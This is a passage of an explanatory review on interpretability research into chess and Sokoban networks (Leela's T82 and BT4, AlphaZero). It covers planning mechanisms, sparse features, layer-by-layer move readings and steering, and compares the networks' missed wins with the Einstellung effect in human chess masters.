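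### Networks that can take extra steps

Some game-playing networks can do more computation on a hard position. One example is a recurrent network, which runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps its internal state between runs, trained to play Sokoban. In this game the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its plan as activity on the squares along each box's route, with separate channels for each direction. The activity starts at the boxes and the targets, and with repeated passes it spreads forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles create negative activity, which travels back along a route and removes the steps that lead to a dead end. If two routes are equally good, they suppress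 each other until the one with slightly stronger activity wins. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and found a similar process, and they could make the network take a longer route by editing its plan.

When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra passes, the plans they read from it became more accurate. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that six waiting steps raise the success rate by 4.7%, with the largest gains on levels that need long solutions. Without these steps, the network often walks in circles early in a level and touches no boxes, and its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. Six waiting steps at the start removed about 75% of the early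 circles, so the circles apparently give the network more time to plan. Probes could predict box movements 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy, much further ahead than any lookahead found in T82, but Sokoban has no opponent to interfere with a plan.

In the 2024 Sokoban study, researchers also looked for a mechanism that compares plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network had none. A year later, researchers traced the connections between the channels that store the plan and found the suppression between rival routes. Failing to find a comparison mechanism in T82 would likewise be weak evidence that it has none.

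T82 has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot gain time as the Sokoban network does. It also keeps no internal state between moves, so once the pawn has captured on g6, the network has to find rook to h4 again from the new position.

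## Pattern features inside the network compared with human chunks

Patching and probes show that T82's vectors hold information about a later move, but not what else they contain. To learn more, Lin and colleagues split the computation of a newer Leela network, BT4, into small parts called features, which a chess player can inspect one at a time. One feature, for example, is active on squares that an enemy rook defends. Defence is also one of the relations Chase and Simon used to describe chunks, so the network's features can be compared with the patterns in a master's memory.

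BT4 has the same general design as T82, with 15 layers, but uses 1,024 numbers per square and 32 heads per layer. When it played its top move from a single forward pass, it won all five games against a human rated above 2100.

### Splitting a layer into features

A single number inside a network seldom has one clear meaning. The network has to represent more facts than it has numbers, so it stores them in overlapping form, and the same number may rise for several unrelated reasons. Lin's team separated the facts in three steps:

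1. They ran BT4 on positions from Lichess games and recorded what went into and came out of each layer's attention heads, and likewise for the sub-network that processes each square separately. The training data covered 800 million squares.
2. For each of these 30 components they trained a replacement with 16,384 features. On any one square the replacement can use only 30 of them, and it has to reproduce the original output as closely as it can.
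3. They looked at the squares where a feature was strongest, guessed what it meant, wrote the guess down as a chess rule, and counted how often the rule held.

The output of a replacement for one square is

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that square, $d_i$ is a fixed vector belonging to that feature, and $b$ is a constant. At most 30 of the $z_i$ differ from zero. In the attention replacements, $z_i$ is itself a sum of contributions from the 64 squares, so a researcher can see that a feature active on h7 gets its strength from, say, a bishop on d3.

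The replacements explain more than 60% of the variation in each component's output, with the worst fit for attention in the middle layers. Because they are imperfect copies, the team intervened in the original network instead. They changed a square's vector $h$ to $h + \alpha z_i d_i$, then let the remaining layers run as usual. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 removes the feature's contribution, and −2 subtracts it twice.

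### What the features respond to

The table lists some of the features that Lin's team checked against rules. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

| Feature is active on | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy knights | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The player's own pawns | 0 | 100% | 100% |
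| Squares an enemy rook defends along its row | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares the player's own knight can reach | 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares the player's own bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Enemy pieces that one of the player's pawns can take | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares where the player's own queen or rook gives mate | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
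| The target square of the network's top move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |

The features for single pieces match their descriptions exactly, while those for threats match much less well. Low recall often means that several features each cover only some of the cases the description includes. Low precision is a bigger problem, because it means the feature is often active where the description is false. A feature's label can also go further than the test supports. Lin and colleagues call the feature in layer 13 a checkmate feature, but they tested it only against a rule for whether the queen or rook could give check on that square.

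Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored samples of features on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which kind they were looking at. They rated consistency by whether a feature seemed to respond to the same thing each time. The features that replace the sub-networks averaged 4.15, those that replace attention averaged 3.73, and BT4's raw neurons averaged 2.05. The two kinds of feature scored 2.25 and 2.54 on complexity, so the players found them fairly simple as well as consistent.

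The published list covers 21 features selected from roughly 490,000, and Lin's team acknowledge that some others are hard to interpret. The list shows that BT4 has features for these chess relations, but not that most of the network's computation consists of them.

### A mate in one that gets 28.8%

In the main example, White can mate in one move. White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and a pawn on f6. Black has a pawn on h7, a knight on g7 and a rook on f7. Taking the h7 pawn with the queen is mate because the bishop protects the queen there and Black's knight blocks the rook from recapturing.

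BT4 gives this move 28.8%. It prefers taking the knight with the f-pawn, at 35.8%, and gives 26.1% to the queen's capture on d7, which is probably a trade of queens. The position is exceptional, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search. (For mates in two, three, four and five moves the figures are 97.0%, 89.0%, 77.6% and 70.7%.)

Lin's team changed the features behind the mating move one group at a time. The last column gives the team's probabilities as log odds, the unit used for the patching results.

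| Change | Probability of queen takes h7 | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | – |
| Cut the link from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.4% | −0.3 |
| Subtract those three features twice over | 0.7% | −4.0 |
| Copy the "enemy rook defends this" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% | −1.4 |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% | +3.2 |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% | +3.3 |

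The first change tests the bishop's support. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's control of h7 from d3, and their output vectors point in nearly the same direction. Cutting the link in all three has little effect, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Subtracting each one twice almost eliminates the move. This goes further than removing them, because it pushes the vector past zero to values that a real bishop might never produce. The network depends on the bishop's control of h7, but the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much.

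In the second test, the rook feature is active on g7, which the rook defends, and inactive on h7. Copying it to h7 imitates a position where the rook protects the pawn. Several later features for an attack on h7 then switch off, and the checkmate feature in layer 13 loses about a third of its strength. The probability of the mating move falls, as it should when the capture would be a blunder, but it is still 9.32%.

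Removing the feature for the pawn on g2 affects the mating move's chances more than any other single-feature change, and it makes BT4 play the mate. Removing the pawn itself has nearly the same effect, which is good evidence that this feature represents the pawn. It is less clear why an unrelated pawn should matter. Lin and colleagues point out that the pawn protects the queen on h3. When they remove the pawn feature, a later feature for queen exchanges weakens by 37%, and that later feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. On their account, the network then treats the queen as exposed and favours moving it.

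The reported figures support this only in part. Directly weakening the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the mating move by 3.6 percentage points and of the capture on d7 by 2.0. Removing the pawn feature raised the mating move by 62 points but cut the capture on d7 from 26.1% to 0.3%, even though that is also a queen move. Most of the effect must depend on unidentified features.

### The knight sacrifice in BT4

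Lin's team also traced the three-ply puzzle with the knight sacrifice. In BT4, features for a rook attack are active on h4 before the knight has moved, and an attention feature in layer 14 passes this information to g6. Head L12H12 makes a similar transfer in T82, which has different weights and was studied by different methods.

Patching showed no clear role for Black's reply, but the BT4 analysis identifies a feature on g6 that registers that the pawn on h7 defends this square. The network thus represents that Black can take the knight, which is a step towards representing that Black will. But this is still a fact about the current position, and a player could know it without imagining the capture.

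In another position, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and the network finds a knight move that defends the square. One attention feature writes to h7 the information that the knight can defend it, and another carries this information to the square where the knight should go. As in the sacrifice, information moves from a square that matters later to the square of the next move, but here the later event is a threat that the move prevents.

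### Separate support for rival moves

Lin's team checked whether two candidate moves depend on the same features. They took the network's top two moves in many positions, listed the 100 features that most influenced each move, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Positions | Overlap | Features shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
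| Top move ahead by at least 80 points | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Features picked at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The last column follows from the overlap figures. Even when the same piece makes both moves, about three quarters of the features behind one move are missing from the other move's list. In positions with a clear favourite, removing an early feature from a move's list changed the later features on that list by 67.1% on average, but changed those on the rival move's list by only 1.8%. BT4 apparently builds support for each move separately and at the same time. The information then collects on the moves' source and target squares, where the policy head reads it.

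A human comparing two lines can judge where each one leads and choose on that basis, as Cortlever did. In BT4, by contrast, the two sets of features could each add up cues in favour of a move without evaluating the position that follows. The moves' scores would then be compared only in the policy head's final step, which turns them into probabilities. The same could be true in Cruz's positions with two good lines.

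In the position with mate on h7, BT4 represents the bishop's support, the missing defender and the possible mate, but still ranks capturing the knight higher. A player who compares outcomes would easily choose checkmate over winning a knight, and Leela's search would choose it as soon as it reached the mate. At least in this position, BT4's scores do not come from comparing final results.

Overlap alone cannot show whether the network compares continuations, because a few shared features, or features too weak to enter the top 100, might carry the comparison. A more direct approach would look for features that distinguish a good continuation from a bad one. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, argued that methods based on a single internal state cannot explain multi-step reasoning, and trained sparse features on contrasts between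 better and worse lines of play. Such features show how the network represents lines that a search has already produced, but they do not show whether the network contrasts those lines on its own during one pass.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

People named BT4's features after the features had been found. An older study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), started with human concepts and tested whether AlphaZero's convolutional network had acquired them without ever seeing a human game. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was a co-author.

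They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts came from the Stockfish engine's evaluation, such as its scores for king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. They trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer and at many stages of the network's training, using positions from human games.

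Probes did poorly early in training and improved quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, most concepts became easier for probes to read over the first ten layers and changed little after that. In a 2021 preprint of the same name, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues reported that a probe on the tenth layer explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score.

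Two of the results concern lookahead. The probes could detect whether the opponent threatened mate in one, and their accuracy rose all the way through the network. McGrath's team concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead, including the opponent's move. The other came from the probe's worst errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's static score doesn't account for such captures, which its search handles, but AlphaZero's network had apparently accounted for them already.

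By the standard of the four tests, these results concern only representation. McGrath and colleagues state that a probe measures correlation, and that the network might hold something that only correlates with the human concept. Lin's interventions go beyond correlation because they change the network's choice.

Some human concepts also become harder to detect in the network's deeper layers. In well-trained networks, Stockfish's scores for threats and material are easiest to read from an early layer. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a similar decline in a chess transformer, from strong human concepts in the early layers to weaker ones in the deeper layers. The network may discard the information after using it, or store it in a form that a simple probe cannot read, so the decline doesn't show that the deeper layers do something foreign to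 human chess.

### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

If a network has learned patterns that people lack, looking for human concepts will miss them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for them without human labels. They took a line that AlphaZero's tree search preferred and a line that it rejected from the same position. Then they looked for a direction $v$ in the network's internal values that satisfies

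$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every ply } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the values for the position at ply $t$ of the preferred and the rejected line. Among all such directions they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, so that it would use few of the network's numbers. In effect, a concept is something that the good line has more of than the bad one at every step. For a concept that the good line avoids, the inequality runs the other way.

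Most of these directions were useless or already familiar. In an earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) filtered them in two steps. They first showed positions that exemplify a concept to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero and kept the concept only if training on them improved its choices in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because patterns in human games described them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

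In one surviving example, AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Most players would instead take a pawn on h5 with a rook and continue attacking the black king. AlphaZero's plan is slow and lifts the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, took part in a teaching experiment. Each first tried puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

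Those percentages are based on 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the fourth, who improved by one puzzle. Together the four went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. The preprint describes no comparison group that trained on ordinary puzzles, so the gain could partly come from learning what kind of answer to expect, for example that the natural attacking move is usually wrong. The second set may also have been easier. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, and the players sometimes mentioned that move in their comments but chose another.

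The players' comments show what they found new. In one puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop on g5 to provoke the pawn move h6, then retreats. The idea is well known, but here the pawn on h6 makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster chose the direct developing move, but called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the lines. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two afterwards. Players did not grasp some other concepts. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position where White gives up material for space, but missed the equivalent move in the later test.

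Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero know many of the same ideas but differ over when to apply them. People learn rules that direct their attention, such as bringing the king to safety early. AlphaZero gives up material for active pieces more readily than people do, and switches more often between the two sides of the board. Saariluoma's experiment, in which players followed a familiar route to mate and overlooked a shorter one, is consistent with this account of people.

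### Features beside chunks

Chase and Simon found chunks by timing players as they put pieces back on a board, and described the chunks in terms of five relations between pieces. BT4 has features for closely related facts.

| Relation | In human chunks | In BT4's features |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind | Common, as in rows of pawns | Separate detectors for knights, pawns and so on |
| Same colour | Very common | Own and enemy pieces have different detectors |
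| Closeness | Very common | Squares next to the player's own king |
| Defence | Common | Squares that an enemy rook defends |
| Attack | Rare, except between neighbours and in attacks on the king | Captures, checks and mate threats |

Network features and human chunks differ most on attacks, which many of the published features encode. This may be partly because the players in the human studies had to rebuild positions, which requires knowing where the pieces stand, while the network has to choose moves, which requires knowing what the pieces can do. The match is better where the human task was closer to choosing a move. Experts who had to decide whether a king was in check handled several attackers in parallel, much as BT4's features for checks work on all squares at once.

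The units also differ in size. A chunk is a group of several pieces on particular squares, while the rook feature represents a single relation that can hold on any square. BT4 represents a formation like White's attack on h7 through many such features together, including bishop control, the absence of a defending rook, and an available queen check. These features are closer to the relations among a chunk's pieces than to the chunk itself. Schut's concepts, which span a whole plan, are broader than a chunk.

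Pawns show how much the comparison depends on method. Most of the chunks Chase and Simon found contained a chain of pawns, but the concepts that probes detected least well in AlphaZero were disproportionately about pawns. McGrath's team think this may be because their probes could use only a few of the network's activations, while information about pawns is spread over many squares.

Researchers have good evidence that human chunks exist, but the rule that leads from a chunk to a move is mostly theory. In BT4, a researcher can alter the supposed "if" part of such a rule by making h7 look defended, and the move loses probability. The features themselves are less certain, because their number and size depend on the settings of the replacement. Lin's team chose 16,384 per component, so the total does not measure how many patterns BT4 knows and cannot be compared with the estimate of 50,000 chunks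 for a master.

BT4 also has no memory limit like the one that made chunks necessary. The CHREST model holds three chunks at a time, while each replacement in BT4 uses up to 30 features on each of 64 squares, or 1,920. Every layer also has access to the whole board. Because the network never has to select a few groups of pieces and rebuild the rest from memory, it doesn't need to store pieces in larger units.

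For the same reason, no experiment on BT4 corresponds to the recall task. The nearest equivalent would be running the replacements on boards with the pieces scattered at random. If 30 features per square reproduced the network's values much less accurately there than on positions from games, the features would depend on familiar arrangements, as a master's chunks do. Lin's team drew their positions from Lichess games, where the arrangements are ordinary.

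## When the network finds the winning move and plays another, and a human parallel

Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that Leela's T82 network favours after each layer, which features and probes don't show. They found that T82 often ranks the winning move first partway through its layers but then plays another move. Strong chess players also miss winning moves, for a reason that sounds similar. They think of a familiar solution and stick with it.

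### Reading a move from every layer

The method is the logit lens, named after logits, the raw scores that the policy head turns into probabilities. It takes the vectors of all 64 squares after a chosen layer, leaves out everything that later layers would add, and passes the result to the policy head. This gives a probability for every legal move, as if T82 ended at that layer.

T82 rescales its vectors after every step, and its policy head was trained on vectors that had gone through all the rescaling. Sandmann's team therefore set the contributions of the later attention heads and sub-networks to zero but kept the later rescaling. They trained nothing new. Some versions of the lens for language models train a small translator for each layer to bring that layer's reading closer to the final output. This would smooth out the disagreements between layers that Sandmann's team wanted to study.

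The policy head was trained only on the final layer's vectors. A weak move at layer 6 may therefore mean that the layer holds little useful information, or that it holds information the head can't decode. The ranking at layer 6 also exists only because a researcher computed it, and T82 never uses it to choose a move. But the probabilities are about as concentrated in the early layers as at the end, and the moves get better with depth, so the readings are not noise.

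Researchers number T82's 15 layers from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last. The ratings in the table come from the tournament in which the full network reached 2268.

| Reading taken after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

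Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, gains only 89 Elo points over the next five layers, and climbs steeply from layer 12. The last layer alone adds 598 points, so by the Elo formula the full network should score about 97% against a version that stops one layer earlier. Each layer's ranking of the legal moves also has little to do with the final ranking until about layer 12, so T82's later layers don't just raise the probability of a move that early layers already ranked first.

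The flat stretch in strength across the middle layers fits the patching results. Information about the third ply matters most around layers 10 and 11, head L12H12 then moves it to the first ply's square, and strength starts to rise sharply at layer 12. The middle layers may be collecting information that the policy head can use only after later heads move it to the right squares, but the timing alone doesn't prove this.

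### One puzzle, layer by layer

One of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues trace closely resembles the knight sacrifice on g6, but with Black to move. Black's knight checks on g3, White's h-pawn takes it, and Black's rook mates on h6.

| After layer | Top move | Its probability | Probability of knight to g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Queen to f2 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | Queen takes e5 | 23.4% | 0.1% |
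| 4 | Queen takes b2 | 27.6% | 0.4% |
| 6 | Knight to g3 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 9 | Queen to g1, check | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| 11 | Knight to g3 | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| 13 | Knight to g3 | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 14 | Knight to g3 | 87.6% | 87.6% |

At the input, no information has moved between squares, so the reading reflects little more than a general bias towards queen moves. Captures rank highest from layer 0 to layer 5. The knight sacrifice then moves narrowly into first place, falls behind a queen check that gives away the queen, and returns to first. Sandmann and colleagues describe the sequence as chess rules of thumb, each more complex than the last.

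The leading move at layer 12, rook to h6, is also the third ply of the solution. Sandmann's team treat it as a positional idea, since it puts the rook on the same file as White's h-pawn and king. But the vectors at that layer may instead contain strong information about the rook's later move, which the policy head, built to score current moves, may score as a move to play now. Jenner and colleagues' probe decoded the third ply best at this same layer. One puzzle isn't enough to decide between the two explanations. A fair test would be to count how often the lens shows the third ply as the next move over thousands of puzzles.

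The winning move emerges differently in other solved puzzles. In one, the right queen capture leads at layer 0 with 51% and in most later layers. In another, a bishop sacrifice stays below 2% up to layer 5, reaches about 23% in layers 8 to 11, and takes the lead only at layer 12. In a third, T82 still favours capturing on a5 at layer 13, and the winning knight check comes first only in the final output.

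A move that leads, drops back and returns looks a little like progressive deepening, de Groot's term for going back to a line and following it further. Knight to g3 takes the lead three times. But Cortlever's transcript also records his reasons for going back to rook to b8, as he named White's replies and changed his verdict on them. The lens gives one number for each first move and doesn't show the line behind it. When knight to g3 overtakes the queen check at layer 11, T82 may have extended a line, or an attention head may have brought in an unrelated fact about the white king.

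Cortlever also had to set aside one candidate move to consider another, whereas T82 has a score for every legal move at every layer, and all the scores change together. The lens results therefore don't meet the extension test. To meet it, researchers would have to show the line growing, for example with the pawn's capture becoming readable at one layer and the rook's mate at a later one. Cruz found no such order using probes.

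### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not. In their main example, Black can force mate in two by taking on f1 with the queen. T82 instead moves the queen back to c8, which loses.

| After layer | Queen takes f1 | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% |
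| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 14 | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

To find many such cases, the team applied Jenner and colleagues' criteria for puzzles that are hard for a weak network. They kept the puzzles that T82 forgets and required the full network to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves have been played. So T82 can finish the combination in all these puzzles if someone plays the first move for it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that T82 solves under the same criteria.

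In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and most of the correct moves are checks (76.9%) or captures (77.9%). In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, T82 instead plays a quiet move, which is neither a check nor a capture. The share of sacrifices is partly due to the filter, which favours them, as it did in the 2024 study. The 10,000 unfiltered Lichess puzzles give a fairer comparison, with sacrifices in 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones.

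In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player a better chance of winning in the position after the right move than in the position after T82's move. In the example, it puts Black's winning chances at 99.8% after the capture on f1 and 0.3% after queen to c8. Its estimate before either move is only 1.4%, so the value head also misses the combination until the capture has been played.

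The same thing happens in a second example, where White can give up a rook on g7 to win the black queen. The sacrifice has the highest probability at nearly every layer, with 82.7% at layer 10, but the final output ranks a small king move first, at 53.0%. The value head gives White a 99.5% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.9% after the king move.

A one-ply search with the value head would correct most of these mistakes. This probably explains part of the gain Monroe and colleagues found when they let Leela-CF evaluate every legal move instead of playing the policy head's first choice.

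### Whether lookahead put the right move first

The right move can lead at some layer by luck. Early layers favour captures, most forgotten solutions are captures, and the lens reads each puzzle at several layers before the end, any of which could rank the right move first. In the f1 example, the right move already leads at layer 0, but the next three moves there are also queen captures, so its lead probably reflects a preference for captures more than recognition of the mate. By layer 12, however, the other three queen captures have fallen below 4% and the right one has risen to 88.3%, so by then something distinguishes it from them.

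Sandmann's team repeated the 2024 experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the network looks ahead in them too. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, which the team attributed to the right move's low final probability. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 that links the third ply's target square to the first ply's lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In the f1 example, it reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

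Probes predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles and 90% in solved ones. Probes on an untrained copy of T82 also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap comes from the puzzles rather than from weaker lookahead.

Among puzzles where patching shows lookahead and the right move still leads at layer 13, cutting the single L12H12 weight knocked that move out of first place in 29.9%. That is a large share for one weight, and good evidence that lookahead supports the right move in many forgotten puzzles. In the other 70%, other heads may carry the same information, or a simpler pattern may support the move.

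The evidence is consistent with the team's main claim that lookahead works normally in forgotten puzzles and something later outweighs it, but it does not show that T82 had worked out the win in every case. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still leads after the last layer's attention heads have run and loses its lead only in the sub-network that follows. That sub-network processes each square separately, so the right move loses out without any new information from the rest of the board.

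### Steering away from safe moves

Since T82 tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play in general. To measure safety, they used the evaluation from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that scores positions with separate hand-written terms. Four of these terms describe the safety of the player's king, the opponent's threats, the player's threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king.

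For each layer, they calculated how much the moves it favours would change a term $c$ on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, its score for king safety is $0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 10 = 11$. Early and middle layers scored higher on attacking terms, while late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

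This is only a correlation, so the team also intervened. Using ordinary positions, they computed which way to move the vectors after a given layer so that the final output would put more or less weight on one of the terms. They then added a push in that direction while T82 solved puzzles, a technique called steering. The best setting pushed T82 after layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, with a push half as long as the average vector there.

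On the 10,000 general puzzles, this push raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. T82 solved 519 puzzles that it had missed before and lost 129 that it had solved. On the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the same push recovered 71.7%. Pushes in random directions did much less, so merely disturbing the vectors doesn't explain the gain.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which no layer had ever put the right move first, against 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Given the total of 519 solved, the general set has about 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer solves. Nearly half of the gain, about 235 puzzles, therefore came from puzzles that no layer had solved. Steering seems to make T82 attack more in general, which recovers forgotten solutions and also produces new ones. This is better evidence that caution makes T82 miss puzzles than that caution explains each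 forgotten one.

"Safety" may also overstate the preference. Stockfish's terms are calculated one ply after the move, when the opponent can still take whatever the player has offered. Almost any sacrifice therefore scores badly on the term that counts the opponent's threats, and pushing against that term is close to pushing in favour of sacrifices. A crude rule against leaving pieces where the opponent can take them could produce much of what the team measured. The team acknowledges that Stockfish's terms are stand-ins for T82's own features and may not match them, and that it has not found how the network implements the preference. It saw forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal tests only on T82.

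### What the training asked for

T82's training targets do not seem to explain why it plays the quiet move. The policy head learned to predict how a search divides its visits, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search, with the original training settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, which was its most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the reading at layer 13 was closer to the search's division of visits than T82's final output was.

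If these positions had come up in training, T82 would have learned to play the sacrifice. They most likely never did, so the last layer applies a preference that works well in ordinary games but is wrong here. The last layer helps T82 in general, adding 598 rating points.

The full engine makes up for the mistake by searching, but it needs more rounds to do so. For a move the search hasn't tried, the exploration term is roughly proportional to the move's probability and to the square root of the number of rounds so far. In the f1 example, the right move's probability falls from 30.6% at layer 13 to 5.8% at the end, a factor of about 5.3, so its exploration term needs about 28 times as many rounds to reach the same size. The search would probably turn to the right move sooner than that, because the alternatives lose so badly. Over all forgotten puzzles, the team found that the engine needs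 more search with the final policy than with the one from layer 13, although the final policy guides the search better on solved puzzles.

### A familiar mate that hides a shorter one

Psychologists call the human failure the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. People who had learned one method on several puzzles mostly kept using it when a shorter one was available. When a puzzle could be solved only by the shorter method, 64% of them failed it, compared with 5% of a group without the practice.

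Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the effect in strong chess players, building on Saariluoma's finding that players often choose a familiar mate over a shorter one. Their main position contains a smothered mate, in which White gives up the queen to make a black piece block its own king's escape. Every trained player knows this pattern, which here mates in nine plies, but a less familiar line mates in five. A second version has a black bishop on h5 instead of c6, which rules out the smothered mate and leaves only the shorter one.

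Players thought aloud, had unlimited time, and heard that they should find the shortest way to win. Those who missed the short mate then saw the second version. Weaker players saw only the second version, to measure how hard the short mate is to find. The table gives the share of players who found it. (Candidate Masters are the class that other studies call experts.)

| Players | Average rating | Both mates on the board | Only the short mate |
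|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 2554 | 100% | – |
| International Masters (6) | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (11) | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | 1895 | – | 63% |
| Class B (8) | 1677 | – | 13% |
| Class C (8) | 1506 | – | 0% |

With the smothered mate available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did when it was absent, Masters about as well as Class B, and Candidate Masters as badly as Class C. The familiar pattern lowered their performance on this task by the equivalent of about 600 rating points. The groups are small (18% is two Masters), but a second experiment with four other positions produced a gap of similar size.

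Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who found the short mate took a median of 7 to 10 seconds, and those who gave up had looked for 8 or 9, so the stronger players didn't succeed by searching longer. Bilalić and colleagues think the stronger players had met the rarer pattern more often and could recall it within those few seconds. Twelve other experts, shown both solutions, guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the short mate, but none did.

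One position in the second experiment resembles a forgotten puzzle more closely. White can play a familiar knight check that wins some material, or give up the queen on h6 and mate two moves later. All the International Masters and grandmasters found the queen sacrifice, compared with 67% of Masters and 42% of Candidate Masters.

### Where the players looked

Because players may describe their own search wrongly, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded the eye movements of Candidate Masters as they worked on the two versions of the smothered-mate position. Players who had found the smothered mate said they were searching for a better solution but kept looking at squares that matter for the one they had.

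*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), reports that the players spent little time on the squares that matter only for the short mate, and none of them found it. A separate group, who saw the version without the smothered mate, at first divided their attention about equally between those squares and the ones that matter for the smothered mate. They turned to the squares for the short mate shortly before they announced it, and all of them found it.

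The familiar idea also kept distracting players after it stopped working. Players who started with the second version solved it in 37 seconds on average, while those who had already struggled with the version containing both mates took 78 seconds.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave experts and novices positions where the familiar move and the best move were in different parts of the board. Experts who found the best move gradually stopped looking at the familiar one, while players who chose the familiar move kept looking at it. The effect has limits, since all the experts and most of the novices avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder.

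### How the two failures differ

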